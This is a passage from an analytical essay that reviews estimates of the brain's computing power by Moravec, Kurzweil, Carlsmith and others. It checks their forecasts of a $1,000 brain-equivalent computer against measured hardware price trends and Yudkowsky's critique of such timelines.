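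The range could be too low or too high. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a single neuron, and it needed so much computation that simulating a whole brain this way might take 10^21 FLOP/s. But less computation than the range suggests might be enough, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's activity, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower figure more convincing, though he noted that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

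**The functional method** is Moravec's. Carlsmith scaled up from the retina to the whole brain in several ways. He got 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s from Moravec's own figure for the retina, and 10^16 to 10^20 from neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells. He also tried the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts images into a thousand categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and the network needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to match that speed.

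To scale this up to the whole brain, Carlsmith assumed in his middle case that the visual cortex uses 1% of its capacity for this kind of task, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's capacity, and that a network would need a hundred times more computing to match a person. That gives 10^12 FLOP/s for this share of the brain and 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for all of it. Other assumptions gave him estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He called the inputs "very made-up" and used the result only as weak evidence that his mechanistic range wasn't far too low.

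**The limit method** uses physics to set an upper bound on computation. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit at *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, a computer using the same power can't exceed 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. With current designs for multiplying numbers, the limit is about 10^19 FLOP/s.

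This ceiling doesn't strictly limit how much computation it would take to match the brain. The brain may not do anything that resembles a FLOP, and in theory a computation can be arbitrarily complicated while erasing very few bits. Several experts were still confident that the requirement is far below the ceiling, and Carlsmith partly deferred to them.

**The communication method** compares how quickly brains and computers move information around. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain does no better at this than the V100, an Nvidia AI chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts used a standard test in which supercomputers search a large random network, and counted each signal through a synapse as one step of the search. By that measure, the brain performs 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps per second. Leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s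 for each step per second, so a brain with the same ratio would have 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. There is no particular reason to expect the brain to share that ratio, and Carlsmith hadn't checked either calculation.

He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. He put the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

These are Carlsmith's own judgements, and he acknowledged that little supports them. He isn't a neuroscientist, and he suspected that his way of finding experts favoured people who expect low requirements. The experts' views also depended heavily on where they placed the burden of proof. Some started from a simple model of the neuron and wanted evidence that more detail was necessary, while others started from the full biology and wanted evidence that anything could be left out.

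Neuroscientists can't yet settle that disagreement. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 no simulation behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. Better data might not be enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns but couldn't work out from them how the chip processed information.

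A computer also needs enough memory and communication, not just FLOP/s. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a very large brain simulation, he had to regenerate its connections at every time step because he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store them. Carlsmith assumed that memory and communication would be adequate, so a machine rated at 10^15 FLOP/s might still fall short if it lacks either.

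### Dettmers and Byrnes on dendrites

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, arrived at a much higher number in 2015 and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. His estimate was:

8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 200 time steps per second × 10,000 synapses × 5 × 250 × 5 ≈ 10^21 FLOP/s

The first three numbers are Kurzweil's 1999 count with ten times as many synapses, and they come to 1.7 × 10^17. The rest is for dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. Dendrites can produce their own electrical spikes, so Dettmers thought a realistic model had to include them. He assumed 250 branches per neuron. The two fives are there because his model includes the five most recent time steps, once for the synapses and once for the branches.

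Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, replied in 2021 that these numbers shouldn't all be multiplied. Multiplying synapses by branches means doing a separate calculation for each of the 2.5 million synapse-branch pairs in a neuron, even though most synapses aren't on the branch they are paired with. A program could add up the inputs on each branch and then combine the branches, which takes about 10,250 steps. It could also update a running record of the neuron's state instead of looking back over old time steps. And it could skip most synapses, because most have received no signal in the last few hundred milliseconds.

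These changes reduce the total by factors of roughly 250, 25 and 10. Byrnes put the combined reduction at about 50,000, which would lower 10^21 to 2 × 10^16. He asked readers not to treat that as his own estimate. He was only arguing against 10^21, and he deferred to Carlsmith for an estimate of the actual figure.

Dettmers had said that even 10^21 was too low, because it left out processes such as the changing activity of genes inside neurons. Byrnes answered that biology often does simple things in complicated ways. The neural circuits that produce rhythms have puzzled neuroscientists for generations, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code that computes a sine wave. He admitted that this was more of an intuition than a proof. Even so, to show that AGI is out of reach, Dettmers would need a minimum amount of computation that no program could get below, and he had calculated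 only the computation needed for one way of simulating neurons. By the time Byrnes replied, Dettmers had gone further and written that he believed AGI would be physically impossible on classical computers.

Byrnes makes the stronger argument about multiplication, but he doesn't refute the possibility that dendrites do a lot of computing. Carlsmith also lists that possibility as one reason his own range could be too low.

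### The estimates compared

The table treats calculations, instructions and FLOP as the same thing.

| Author | Year | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Moravec's figure as the minimum, a count of synaptic signals as the maximum | 10^14 to 10^17 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Count of connections | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Models of three regions, plus a safety margin | 10^16 |
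| Kurzweil | 2005 | Copying a particular person | 10^19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Emulation at level 4 | 10^18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Emulation at level 5 | 10^22 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Emulation at level 6 | 10^25 |
| Dettmers | 2015 | Synapses multiplied by dendritic branches | 10^21 |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Mechanistic method | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
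| Carlsmith | 2020 | Overall judgement | 10^15 probably enough |

Moravec's 10^14, Kurzweil's 10^16 and Kurzweil's earlier 2 × 10^16 all lie inside Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Moravec's figure is a tenth of Carlsmith's best guess, and Kurzweil's 10^16 is ten times that guess. Kurzweil's 10^19 and the roadmap's figures lie outside the range, but they are estimates of the computing power needed to copy a person.

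Falling within a range that spans a factor of ten thousand is weak evidence that an estimate is right, especially since nearly every estimate uses the same rough counts of neurons and synapses. Either man could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but nobody has shown that he was. A forecaster who relied on their figures was using numbers that a careful reviewer still found plausible in 2020.

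## The forecast of a $1,000 brain-equivalent computer

The first three links of the argument give the date of a $1,000 brain-equivalent computer as:

start year + doubling time × log2(operations needed / operations that $1,000 buys today)

In his 2008 *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec estimated that PCs would match the brain's computing power in "about 20 or 30 years". A typical PC then ran at about 10,000 MIPS, which was 10,000 times too slow by his estimate of the brain. Closing that gap would take 13.3 doublings, since log2(10,000) is 13.3. That comes to 20 years (2028) if speed doubles every 18 months, or almost 27 years (2035) if it doubles every two years.

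Moravec was being cautious, because he wrote in the same article that computing power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s. At that pace the gap would have closed in 2021. But his own examples show that the pace had already slowed. *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999), the first version of the article, mentioned a $1,600 iBook that did a little over 500 MIPS. The 2008 version has a $1,099 MacBook that did 10,000. A dollar therefore bought about 29 times as much computing power after eight or nine years, a doubling every 20 to 22 months.

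### Which errors matter

Rough estimates of the brain didn't trouble the forecasters, probably because a tenfold error moves the date by only 3.3 doublings of computing power. That is a little over three years if computing power doubles annually and under seven if it doubles every two years. Moravec made the same kind of conversion in his exchange with Hanson, equating a hundredfold increase in computing power with "about a seven year advantage". In the same discussion, Sandberg complained that MIPS was a poor measure of computation, but added that the flaw would matter less if everyone was only estimating to the nearest factor of ten.

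An error in the doubling time is more serious, because it multiplies the whole wait. At the iBook's price, $1,000 bought about 310 MIPS at the end of 1999, so reaching Moravec's 100 million MIPS would take 18.3 doublings:

| Doubling time | Date of 10^14 operations per second for $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2018 |
| 18 months | 2027 |
| 2 years | 2036 |
| 3 years | 2055 |

Lengthening the doubling time for computing power per dollar from one year to two delays the $1,000 machine by 18 years. With annual doubling, the brain estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 300,000 to cause the same delay. The forecast dates therefore depended much more on how fast chip prices fell than on assumptions about neurons, which critics mostly argued about.

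### The dates they gave

In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. In 2004 he remembered the forecast a little differently, as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. He had since raised the target to 10^14 operations per second and lowered the price to $1,000, which required a hundred times more computing per dollar than the forecast as he remembered it. He still expected computers to reach the new target by about 2030, because new data from the 1990s had convinced him that computing costs were falling faster than he had thought.

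Kurzweil's target was higher and his dates were earlier. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he expected a $1,000 machine to reach 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2019. A couple of years later, in *The Singularity*, an interview for the website Edge, he expected the same in "about twenty years". The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) preserves his remark to Forbes that the semiconductor industry's projections implied 10^16 for $1,000 by around 2020. An appendix to his book of that year gives the date as 2023.

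The Foresight Institute post on early retirement, from the late 2000s, took a third position. Its author thought 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second would be enough and expected that much computing power to cost "a few hundred, or at most a few thousand" dollars by 2020.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Price | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, mid-1980s, as he recalled it | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
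| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | Around 2020 |
| Moravec, 2008 | 10^14 | A typical PC | 2028 to 2038 |
| Foresight Institute, late 2000s | 10^13 to 10^14 | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars | 2020 |

### The law of accelerating returns

To get from Moravec's iBook to Kurzweil's forecast of 10^16 calculations per second by 2020, computing power would have to double 25 times in 20 years, or about once every ten months. Nobody had seen computing improve that fast for long. Kurzweil expected it because he believed the rate of improvement was itself rising, a pattern he called the law of accelerating returns.

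He derived the law in that appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that each is proportional to the other in a particular way. Computing power depends on how much people know (*V* = *c*1*W*), and people learn faster when they have better computers (d*W*/d*t* = *c*2*V*). Together these give

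d*W*/d*t* = *c*1*c*2*W*

which is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. To get acceleration, he added the resources that the world spends on computing, *N*, and assumed that these grow exponentially too, as *c*3e^(*c*4*t*). If learning is also proportional to *N*, then

d*W*/d*t* = *c*1*c*2*c*3e^(*c*4*t*) × *W*

The growth rate of knowledge is now *c*1*c*2*c*3e^(*c*4*t*), which rises every year, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

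Kurzweil then fitted a curve of this type to the calculating machines and computers of the twentieth century. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the curve is

log10 *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The curve reaches 10^16 in 2023. Its doubling time shrinks from about four years in 1900 to 15 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. This acceleration explains how he could believe that even a thousandfold error in his brain estimate would delay the forecast by only about eight years.

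The algebra is correct, but the acceleration comes entirely from the assumption about *N*. Kurzweil assumed that a given amount of new knowledge always improves computers by the same amount, however close engineers are to a physical limit. He called this conservative, because separate inventions multiply each other's effects. He also argued from history that electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits had each taken over when the previous technology reached its limits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking within about 12 years, and massively parallel, three-dimensional computing to take over as the sixth technology in the series.

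Moravec held a similar view in 1998. His chart of a century of machines curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, and he took this as a hint that doubling times would become still shorter. He knew engineers were predicting that progress would end within a decade. But in the mid-1970s they had also warned that three-micrometre components were close to the limit, and chips had then improved faster than ever.

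Kurzweil said computing power doubled every year because, every two years, chip makers fitted twice as many transistors on a chip and the transistors also ran twice as fast. Together, these improvements quadrupled computing power every two years. But processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s, mainly because faster chips ran too hot. If only the number of transistors doubles, computing power doubles every two years instead of every year.

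*Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains more broadly that Kurzweil cherry-picked the technologies in his charts. When one reader asked for examples, others offered drug discovery, crop yields, nuclear power, processor speed and aircraft speed, where the record dated from 1976. Some readers defended him. One wrote that processor speed was the wrong measure because what matters is computing power per dollar, which was still growing. Another pointed out that many technologies improve by a fairly steady percentage each year. This second defence concedes much of the complaint, because steady percentage growth isn't acceleration.

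Selective examples do little to weaken the $1,000 forecast, because it relies only on the price of computing, for which Kurzweil had a century of data. They cast more doubt on the idea that acceleration is a law, because if technologies often stall, a hundred years of acceleration in computing does not guarantee that the next technology will arrive on time.

### How fast prices actually fell

The forecasters were right about the period they were looking at. In 2017 AI Impacts found that computing power per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years over the previous 25 years, or doubled every 14 months. Over 75 years the average growth was slower, about tenfold every eight years.

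AI Impacts, however, found that the price-performance of recent graphics processing units (GPUs) was growing only tenfold every 10 to 16 years. GPUs were built to draw images by doing many simple calculations at once. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic, and by 2017 GPUs were the cheapest source of it.

The rate depends on the kind of operation. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, or save time and space by storing a rougher version in 16, 8 or 4. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) used prices from online shops to track the cheapest graphics cards on sale. Price-performance was growing tenfold every 17 years for 32-bit operations, every 10 years for 16-bit operations, and about every 5 years for 16-bit "fused" operations, which multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, using special circuits on newer cards. AI Impacts suspected that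 some of the faster progress was a one-time gain from designers giving more of each chip to the shorter numbers.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found faster progress. It fitted a line through data on 470 graphics card models released between 2006 and 2021, and found that their 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.95 years for the best card in each month and 2.07 years for the cards that machine-learning researchers used. Epoch considered any doubling time below two years or above three implausible for this period. It also criticised the earlier estimate of progress in 16-bit fused operations for relying on only nine data points.

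Progress has been faster in the specialised chips used in data centres. According to Epoch AI, the performance buyers got per dollar grew by 49% a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, after inflation. Growth was only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

| Hardware and period | Operations | Doubling time |
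|---|---|---|
| All computers, 25 years to about 2017 | Mixed | 1.2 years |
| Cheapest graphics cards, 2011–2020 | 32-bit | 5.1 years |
| Cheapest graphics cards, 2015–2020 | 16-bit | 3.0 years |
| Cheapest graphics cards, 2015–2020 | 16-bit, fused | 1.5 years |
| 470 graphics cards, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.5 years |
| Data-centre chips, 2023–2025 | Adjusted for length of number | 1.7 years |

None of the later series is close to the 11 months that Kurzweil's curve requires by 2023. The acceleration he and Moravec had seen was real, but it ended around the time Kurzweil published his book.

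### The switch to graphics chips

At the rate of improvement Epoch measured across 470 graphics cards, Moravec's 13.3 doublings from 2008 would have taken until 2041. His forecast came closer than that because a different kind of chip became the cheapest source of computing.

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, had raised this possibility in the 1998 commentary on Moravec's paper. He pointed out that Moravec assumed the cheap machine would be a general-purpose computer, and suggested adding reprogrammable chips to a desktop instead. Moravec agreed that special hardware, such as the graphics hardware of the day, sometimes helped, but thought "even there the advantage may be fleeting". He had reason for doubt because he had spent a sabbatical in 1992 trying to run his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, twice the speed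 of his desktop workstation.

Graphics chips kept their advantage. By the late 2000s the Foresight Institute author could price a complete system built around them at $2,500 per trillion operations per second. At that price, $1,000 bought 4 × 10^11 operations per second, about forty times what it bought in Moravec's MacBook. This was a gain of more than five doublings for anyone willing to program a graphics chip. Reaching 10^14 would take only eight more doublings, which at 2.46 years each meant about 2029. The switch to graphics chips nearly offset the slower doubling rate, so the forecast stayed close to Moravec's original date.

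Kurzweil could claim some credit for expecting massively parallel computing to take over, since a graphics chip is a massively parallel computer. Chips have remained mostly two-dimensional, however.

### What $1,000 buys

In early 2020 the cheapest 32-bit computing on sale cost $0.03 per billion operations per second, so $1,000 bought about 3.3 × 10^13 operations per second. That price was based on the list price of a graphics card and hadn't improved since 2017. AI Impacts offered $20 on Facebook to anyone who could find a better deal, and nobody claimed it. Computing on ordinary processors was far more expensive. The cheapest of the few popular models that AI Impacts checked in 2017 cost about $0.71 per billion operations per second, although results from different versions of the benchmark differed by a factor of five.

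The best figures for late 2025 are for data-centre chips. To compare chips that use numbers of different lengths, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. On this measure, a dollar bought an average of 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second at the end of 2025. Dividing by 16, 8 or 4 gives the approximate operations per second per dollar for numbers of that many bits, assuming that halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed.

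That assumption does not hold for 32-bit operations, because designers no longer devote much of the chip to them. Nvidia's H200 performs 6.7 × 10^13 32-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI, and cost about $26,000 in 2025. That is 2.6 × 10^12 operations per second for $1,000, less than a tenth of what a graphics card offered for the same money in 2017.

It also makes sense to adjust for inflation, because Moravec chose $1,000 on the reasoning that a thinking machine would have to cost less than a person. US consumer prices roughly doubled between 1998 and 2025, and rose by about 65% between 2005 and 2025. The last two columns of the table make this adjustment, which favors the forecasters, by showing what $1,000 in the dollars of each forecaster's time would buy.

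| Hardware | Operations | Per second, for $1,000 | Moravec's 10^14, in 1998 dollars | Kurzweil's 10^16, in 2005 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, 2017 | Benchmark test | 1.4 × 10^12 | 50 times too slow | 6,000 times too slow |
| Cheapest graphics card, January 2020 | 32-bit | 3.3 × 10^13 | Half as fast as needed | 230 times too slow |
| Average data-centre chip, end of 2025 | 16-bit | 9 × 10^13 | 1.7 times as fast as needed | 70 times too slow |
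| Average data-centre chip, end of 2025 | 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^14 | 3.5 times as fast as needed | 35 times too slow |
| Average data-centre chip, end of 2025 | 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^14 | 7 times as fast as needed | 17 times too slow |

These figures make the forecasts look better than they should, because they use peak speeds from specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach, and leave out the price of the rest of the computer. On the other hand, most of the money in Epoch's average goes to Nvidia, which charges a high margin, and this lowers the average performance per dollar. Google's TPU v6e performs about 2.3 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second per $1,000 of cost to Google, but outside buyers couldn't get it at that price.

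**Moravec's** first forecast was met well before 2020. At the Foresight post's prices, $10,000 bought 4 × 10^12 operations per second in the late 2000s and would have bought his original figure of 10^13 by about 2012. His later forecast of 10^14 for $1,000 in the 2020s also looks right if graphics chips or AI chips count. Even at 32 bits, the 2020 card was less than one doubling short, and either of the 32-bit trends above would have closed that gap by about 2025. If only ordinary processors count, the forecast is still open. Their price-performance would have to double about every 2.2 years from 2017 to reach the target by 2030, slightly faster than their average since 1940.

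**The Foresight post** was almost exactly right. At the prices of January 2020, 10^13 operations per second cost $300 and 10^14 cost $3,000.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2020 was too high at every numerical precision. Measured in 32-bit operations, $1,000 that year bought less than a two-hundredth of the computing speed he had forecast. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates that 16-bit operations on specialized circuits run roughly ten times faster than 32-bit ones, but even at that speed $1,000 would have bought less than a twentieth of his forecast. If the 49% annual growth since 2023 continues, 10^16 operations per second will cost $1,000, in the dollars he used, by about 2033 at 4-bit precision and about 2036 at 16-bit. His 1999 forecast missed by more because its target was twice as high and its date was earlier.

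### Whether short numbers should count

Whether Moravec's forecast came true depends partly on whether a 4-bit operation counts as one of his instructions. His example of an instruction was adding two ten-digit numbers, each of which takes about 33 bits, so 32-bit operations are the fair comparison. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses 32-bit speed as its standard measure, but notes that AI training usually relies on shorter numbers, which can be processed faster.

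But the forecasts are about doing the brain's work, much of which may not need long numbers. Moravec himself allowed one byte, or 8 bits, to store the state of a synapse, and Bostrom allowed 5 bits for each signal. If those guesses are close, most of the effort in 32-bit arithmetic is wasted and the 8-bit row is the best guide. Machine learning engineers also find 16 bits adequate for most of their work. Shortening numbers can lower the price only so far, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings and two more would leave a single bit.

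Memory is a bigger problem for Moravec's forecast than precision. He thought a machine equivalent to the brain would need 100 terabytes of memory as well as 100 million MIPS, and no $1,000 computer has anything close to that much working memory. A modern graphics card has the speed he specified but a tiny fraction of the memory, so on his scale it is grouped with audio processors rather than with people. Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. In Nvidia's data-centre chips, memory capacity has doubled only about every 3.3 years, less than half as often as 16-bit speed.

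The date also depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought between a tenth and a third of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain, depending on whether the operations were 16-bit or 4-bit. If prices keep falling at the recent rate, $1,000 will buy all of it between 2028 and 2032. At the bottom of his mechanistic range, 10^13 FLOP/s, $1,000 was already enough by 2017. On the same price trend, $1,000 won't buy the 10^17 FLOP/s at the top of the range until about 2040, even with 4-bit operations.

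## From enough hardware to a working mind

A computer that is fast enough still needs a program. Moravec and Kurzweil both expected the program to come soon after the hardware, but for different reasons. Moravec thought AI programs improve whenever researchers get faster machines. Kurzweil thought neuroscientists would work out the brain's methods in time for programmers to copy them.

### Moravec's evidence from the laboratories

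Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about a hundred thousand times as powerful, but the power available to a single AI program stayed at around 1 MIPS. AI researchers took the progress in computing as lower prices rather than higher speed. In the 1950s the few AI centres had used the largest computers of the day. Funding then shrank when the first reasoning and translation programs disappointed, and again when the Vietnam War ended and military research money ran short. Later, more groups had to share the available funding. Moravec also blamed habit and "a lingering opinion" that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

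This ended around 1990, when 1 MIPS cost only $1,000 and a cheaper machine would have saved little. The power available to one program then doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998. Robots began to drive long distances on roads, and software began to transcribe continuous speech. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer, so the same proof would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS.

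Moravec used chess as a comparison. IBM, Cray and other companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, so chess programs kept getting faster throughout the thirty years. They went from playing terribly in 1958 to beating the world champion in 1997. Moravec attributed the improvement to a few good ideas, a store of known openings and endings, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

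Chess is an imperfect comparison because it has exact rules, and a program that searches through possible moves plays better on a faster machine without any new ideas. Nobody in the 1970s had a method for vision or language that turned extra speed into better results so directly. The slow progress before 1990 also fits McCarthy's explanation that the field lacked ideas. The 1990s are better evidence for Moravec because researchers made progress on several unrelated problems within a few years of machines getting faster, although they also had more data and better statistical methods by then.

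Moravec explained why faster computers should make up for some of the missing ideas. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were carefully written by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh many hypotheses with many adjustable numbers, and learning from examples set those numbers better than "overburdened programmers" could. Programs that read printed text in the late 1980s relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. With ten times the computing power, programs could learn unusual typefaces, and the best ones of the late 1990s learned entirely from examples. Sphinx II, a 1992 speech recogniser, learned to detect words from hundreds of hours of volunteers' recordings.

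Moravec saw the same pattern in animals. An insect's genome has a few hundred million bits, enough to specify the connections of its 100,000 neurons. The human genome has only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons, so it can't specify each connection. He concluded that the brain consists largely of regular structures that learning then shapes.

### Kurzweil's route through the brain

Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and thought software was even more critical. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially. The resolution of brain scanners and the amount of scanning data and modelling in databases were both doubling every year, and researchers were quick to turn new data into working models of brain regions. He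 expected this understanding to be complete enough by the end of the 2020s for a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge holds a text conversation and tries to tell the machine from a person. Kurzweil bet that this would happen by 2029.

Understanding of the brain is harder to measure than scanner resolution. AI Impacts noted that Kurzweil showed software developing fast in some sense, but that he did not measure its progress in years or compare it with hardware progress. Jonas and Kording's experiment with a simulated chip suggests that even perfect data might not have improved that understanding much.

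Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, criticised this part of the argument in a 2011 *MIT Technology Review* article written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that the software for human-level AI has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way to duplicate brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought neuroscientists were unlikely to reach the necessary understanding by 2045, because they had barely started and their progress would have to accelerate massively.

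He expected progress to slow down. *Existential risk from AI* reproduces a passage from the article describing a "complexity brake": as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to go further, and their theories become more complicated. Each step in understanding the brain would then be harder than the one before.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design couldn't be as complicated as Allen supposed, because it has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain. Moravec had made the same observation about genomes for a different purpose. The genome's size limits how long a description of the brain's initial design needs to be, but gives little indication of how long people would take to find that description. A short computer program can be very hard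 to discover from its behaviour, and the genome describes a brain that hasn't yet learned anything.

### The case for missing ideas

McCarthy took the most extreme position on hardware, writing in *Basic Questions* that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. Going by Moravec's history, those computers ran at about 1 MIPS, a hundred-millionth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. McCarthy thought human-level AI needed fundamental new ideas, and that nobody could therefore predict when it would come.

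The Singularity Institute shared his emphasis on ideas but, unlike him, thought hardware mattered. Yudkowsky and colleagues described AI in 2010 as "primarily a software problem", but they listed enormous datasets and faster hardware, which made computationally demanding algorithms feasible, among the advantages researchers had over their predecessors. They also noted the risk that if the ideas came late, far more computing power would be available than the first AGI needed, and its owners could run many copies of it at high speed.

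Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, had already called Moore's law "a red herring". He didn't think people could use this price trend to forecast when AI would arrive, or that AI depended on the trend continuing. He also doubted that more thinking could replace a better design. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, but it can't do in four years what a person does in one.

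Yudkowsky also questioned the feedback that Kurzweil relied on, in which better computers help people design still better ones. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from ten years earlier, chips would improve every nineteen months instead of every eighteen. A commenter objected that engineers need modern computers to simulate modern chips. Yudkowsky answered that the engineers could link many old machines together, at a cost that would still be small for Intel. Neither had figures from a chip maker.

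### Yudkowsky's 2021 essay

The fullest criticism of the fourth link came thirteen years later, in Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay responded to a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who had estimated training compute partly from the brain. Yudkowsky thought she was repeating Moravec's mistake with a different quantity. The essay is a series of imaginary conversations in which he argues first with Moravec in 1988 and later with Open Philanthropy. He admitted that he had made the mistake too. He once owned a T-shirt that read "Singularity 2005", and in 1999, as a teenager, he had named 2020 as the most realistic date for AI that surpasses humans.

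His main argument is that the date of AGI depends on three things, and Moravec could graph only one of them. Let *H*(*t*) be the computing power available in year *t*, *K*(*t*) what people know by then about building minds, and *R*(*K*) the computing power that builders with that knowledge need. AGI becomes possible in the first year when

*H*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*))

Moravec had good data on *H*. He substituted his estimate of the brain, *C*, for *R*(*K*(*t*)), which treats the requirement as fixed. Yudkowsky held that the requirement falls every year as knowledge accumulates, but that nobody knows how high it is now or how fast it is falling.

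Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose builders have 10^14 operations per second today but would need 10^20 with what they now know, a gap of about 20 doublings. If hardware speed doubles every two years and new knowledge halves the requirement every year, the gap closes in about 13 years. If new knowledge halves the requirement only every four years, the gap closes in about 27 years. Neither calculation uses the brain's own speed.

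Yudkowsky was confident that AGI could, in principle, use less computation than the brain. Neurons are so slow that a brain can perform only about a hundred sequential steps in a moment of perception, so it has to do a great deal in parallel. A chip can perform a billion sequential steps per second. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by doing its operations in turn, but the reverse often isn't possible. Some tasks that take a brain an enormous number of operations could therefore take a chip far fewer. Neurons are also imprecise, and he estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows at its temperature. He thought it very unlikely that evolution had found the most efficient possible software for such hardware.

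A computer as fast as the brain may still not be enough for people who don't know what to do with it. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* has the imaginary Moravec reasonably argue that, because evolution is blind, competent engineers shouldn't need much more computing power than the brain has. Yudkowsky replies that, if so, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders.

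Yudkowsky's best-known example concerns energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI would arrive in the year engineers learned to supply 20 watts to a computer. Brains and chips use energy so differently that comparing their wattage is useless for forecasting. He expected them to use computation just as differently, and thought people took comparisons of computing power seriously only because they knew so little about how either one would use it.

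The example is too strong as a reply to Moravec, who had compared a piece of neural tissue with a program that did part of the same job. His comparison gave some reason to think that 1,000 MIPS of computing could match a retina at edge detection, whereas no such comparison exists for watts. But Yudkowsky's objection does hold for planning and conversation, because nobody had a comparable program for either. Programmers already understood edge detection, but not most of the tasks that AGI depends on.

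Yudkowsky also argued from history. When Moravec wrote in 1988, most AI programs didn't have a long, expensive training phase, and researchers couldn't train neural networks with more than a few layers. Even in 2007 there was no standard way to turn a lot more computation into much better results. The winning entry that year in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged 107 models because making one model larger didn't help enough. Moravec couldn't have known how the systems of the 2020s would use computation, and Yudkowsky thought that forecasters in 2020 knew just as little about whatever would produce AGI.

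### The replies

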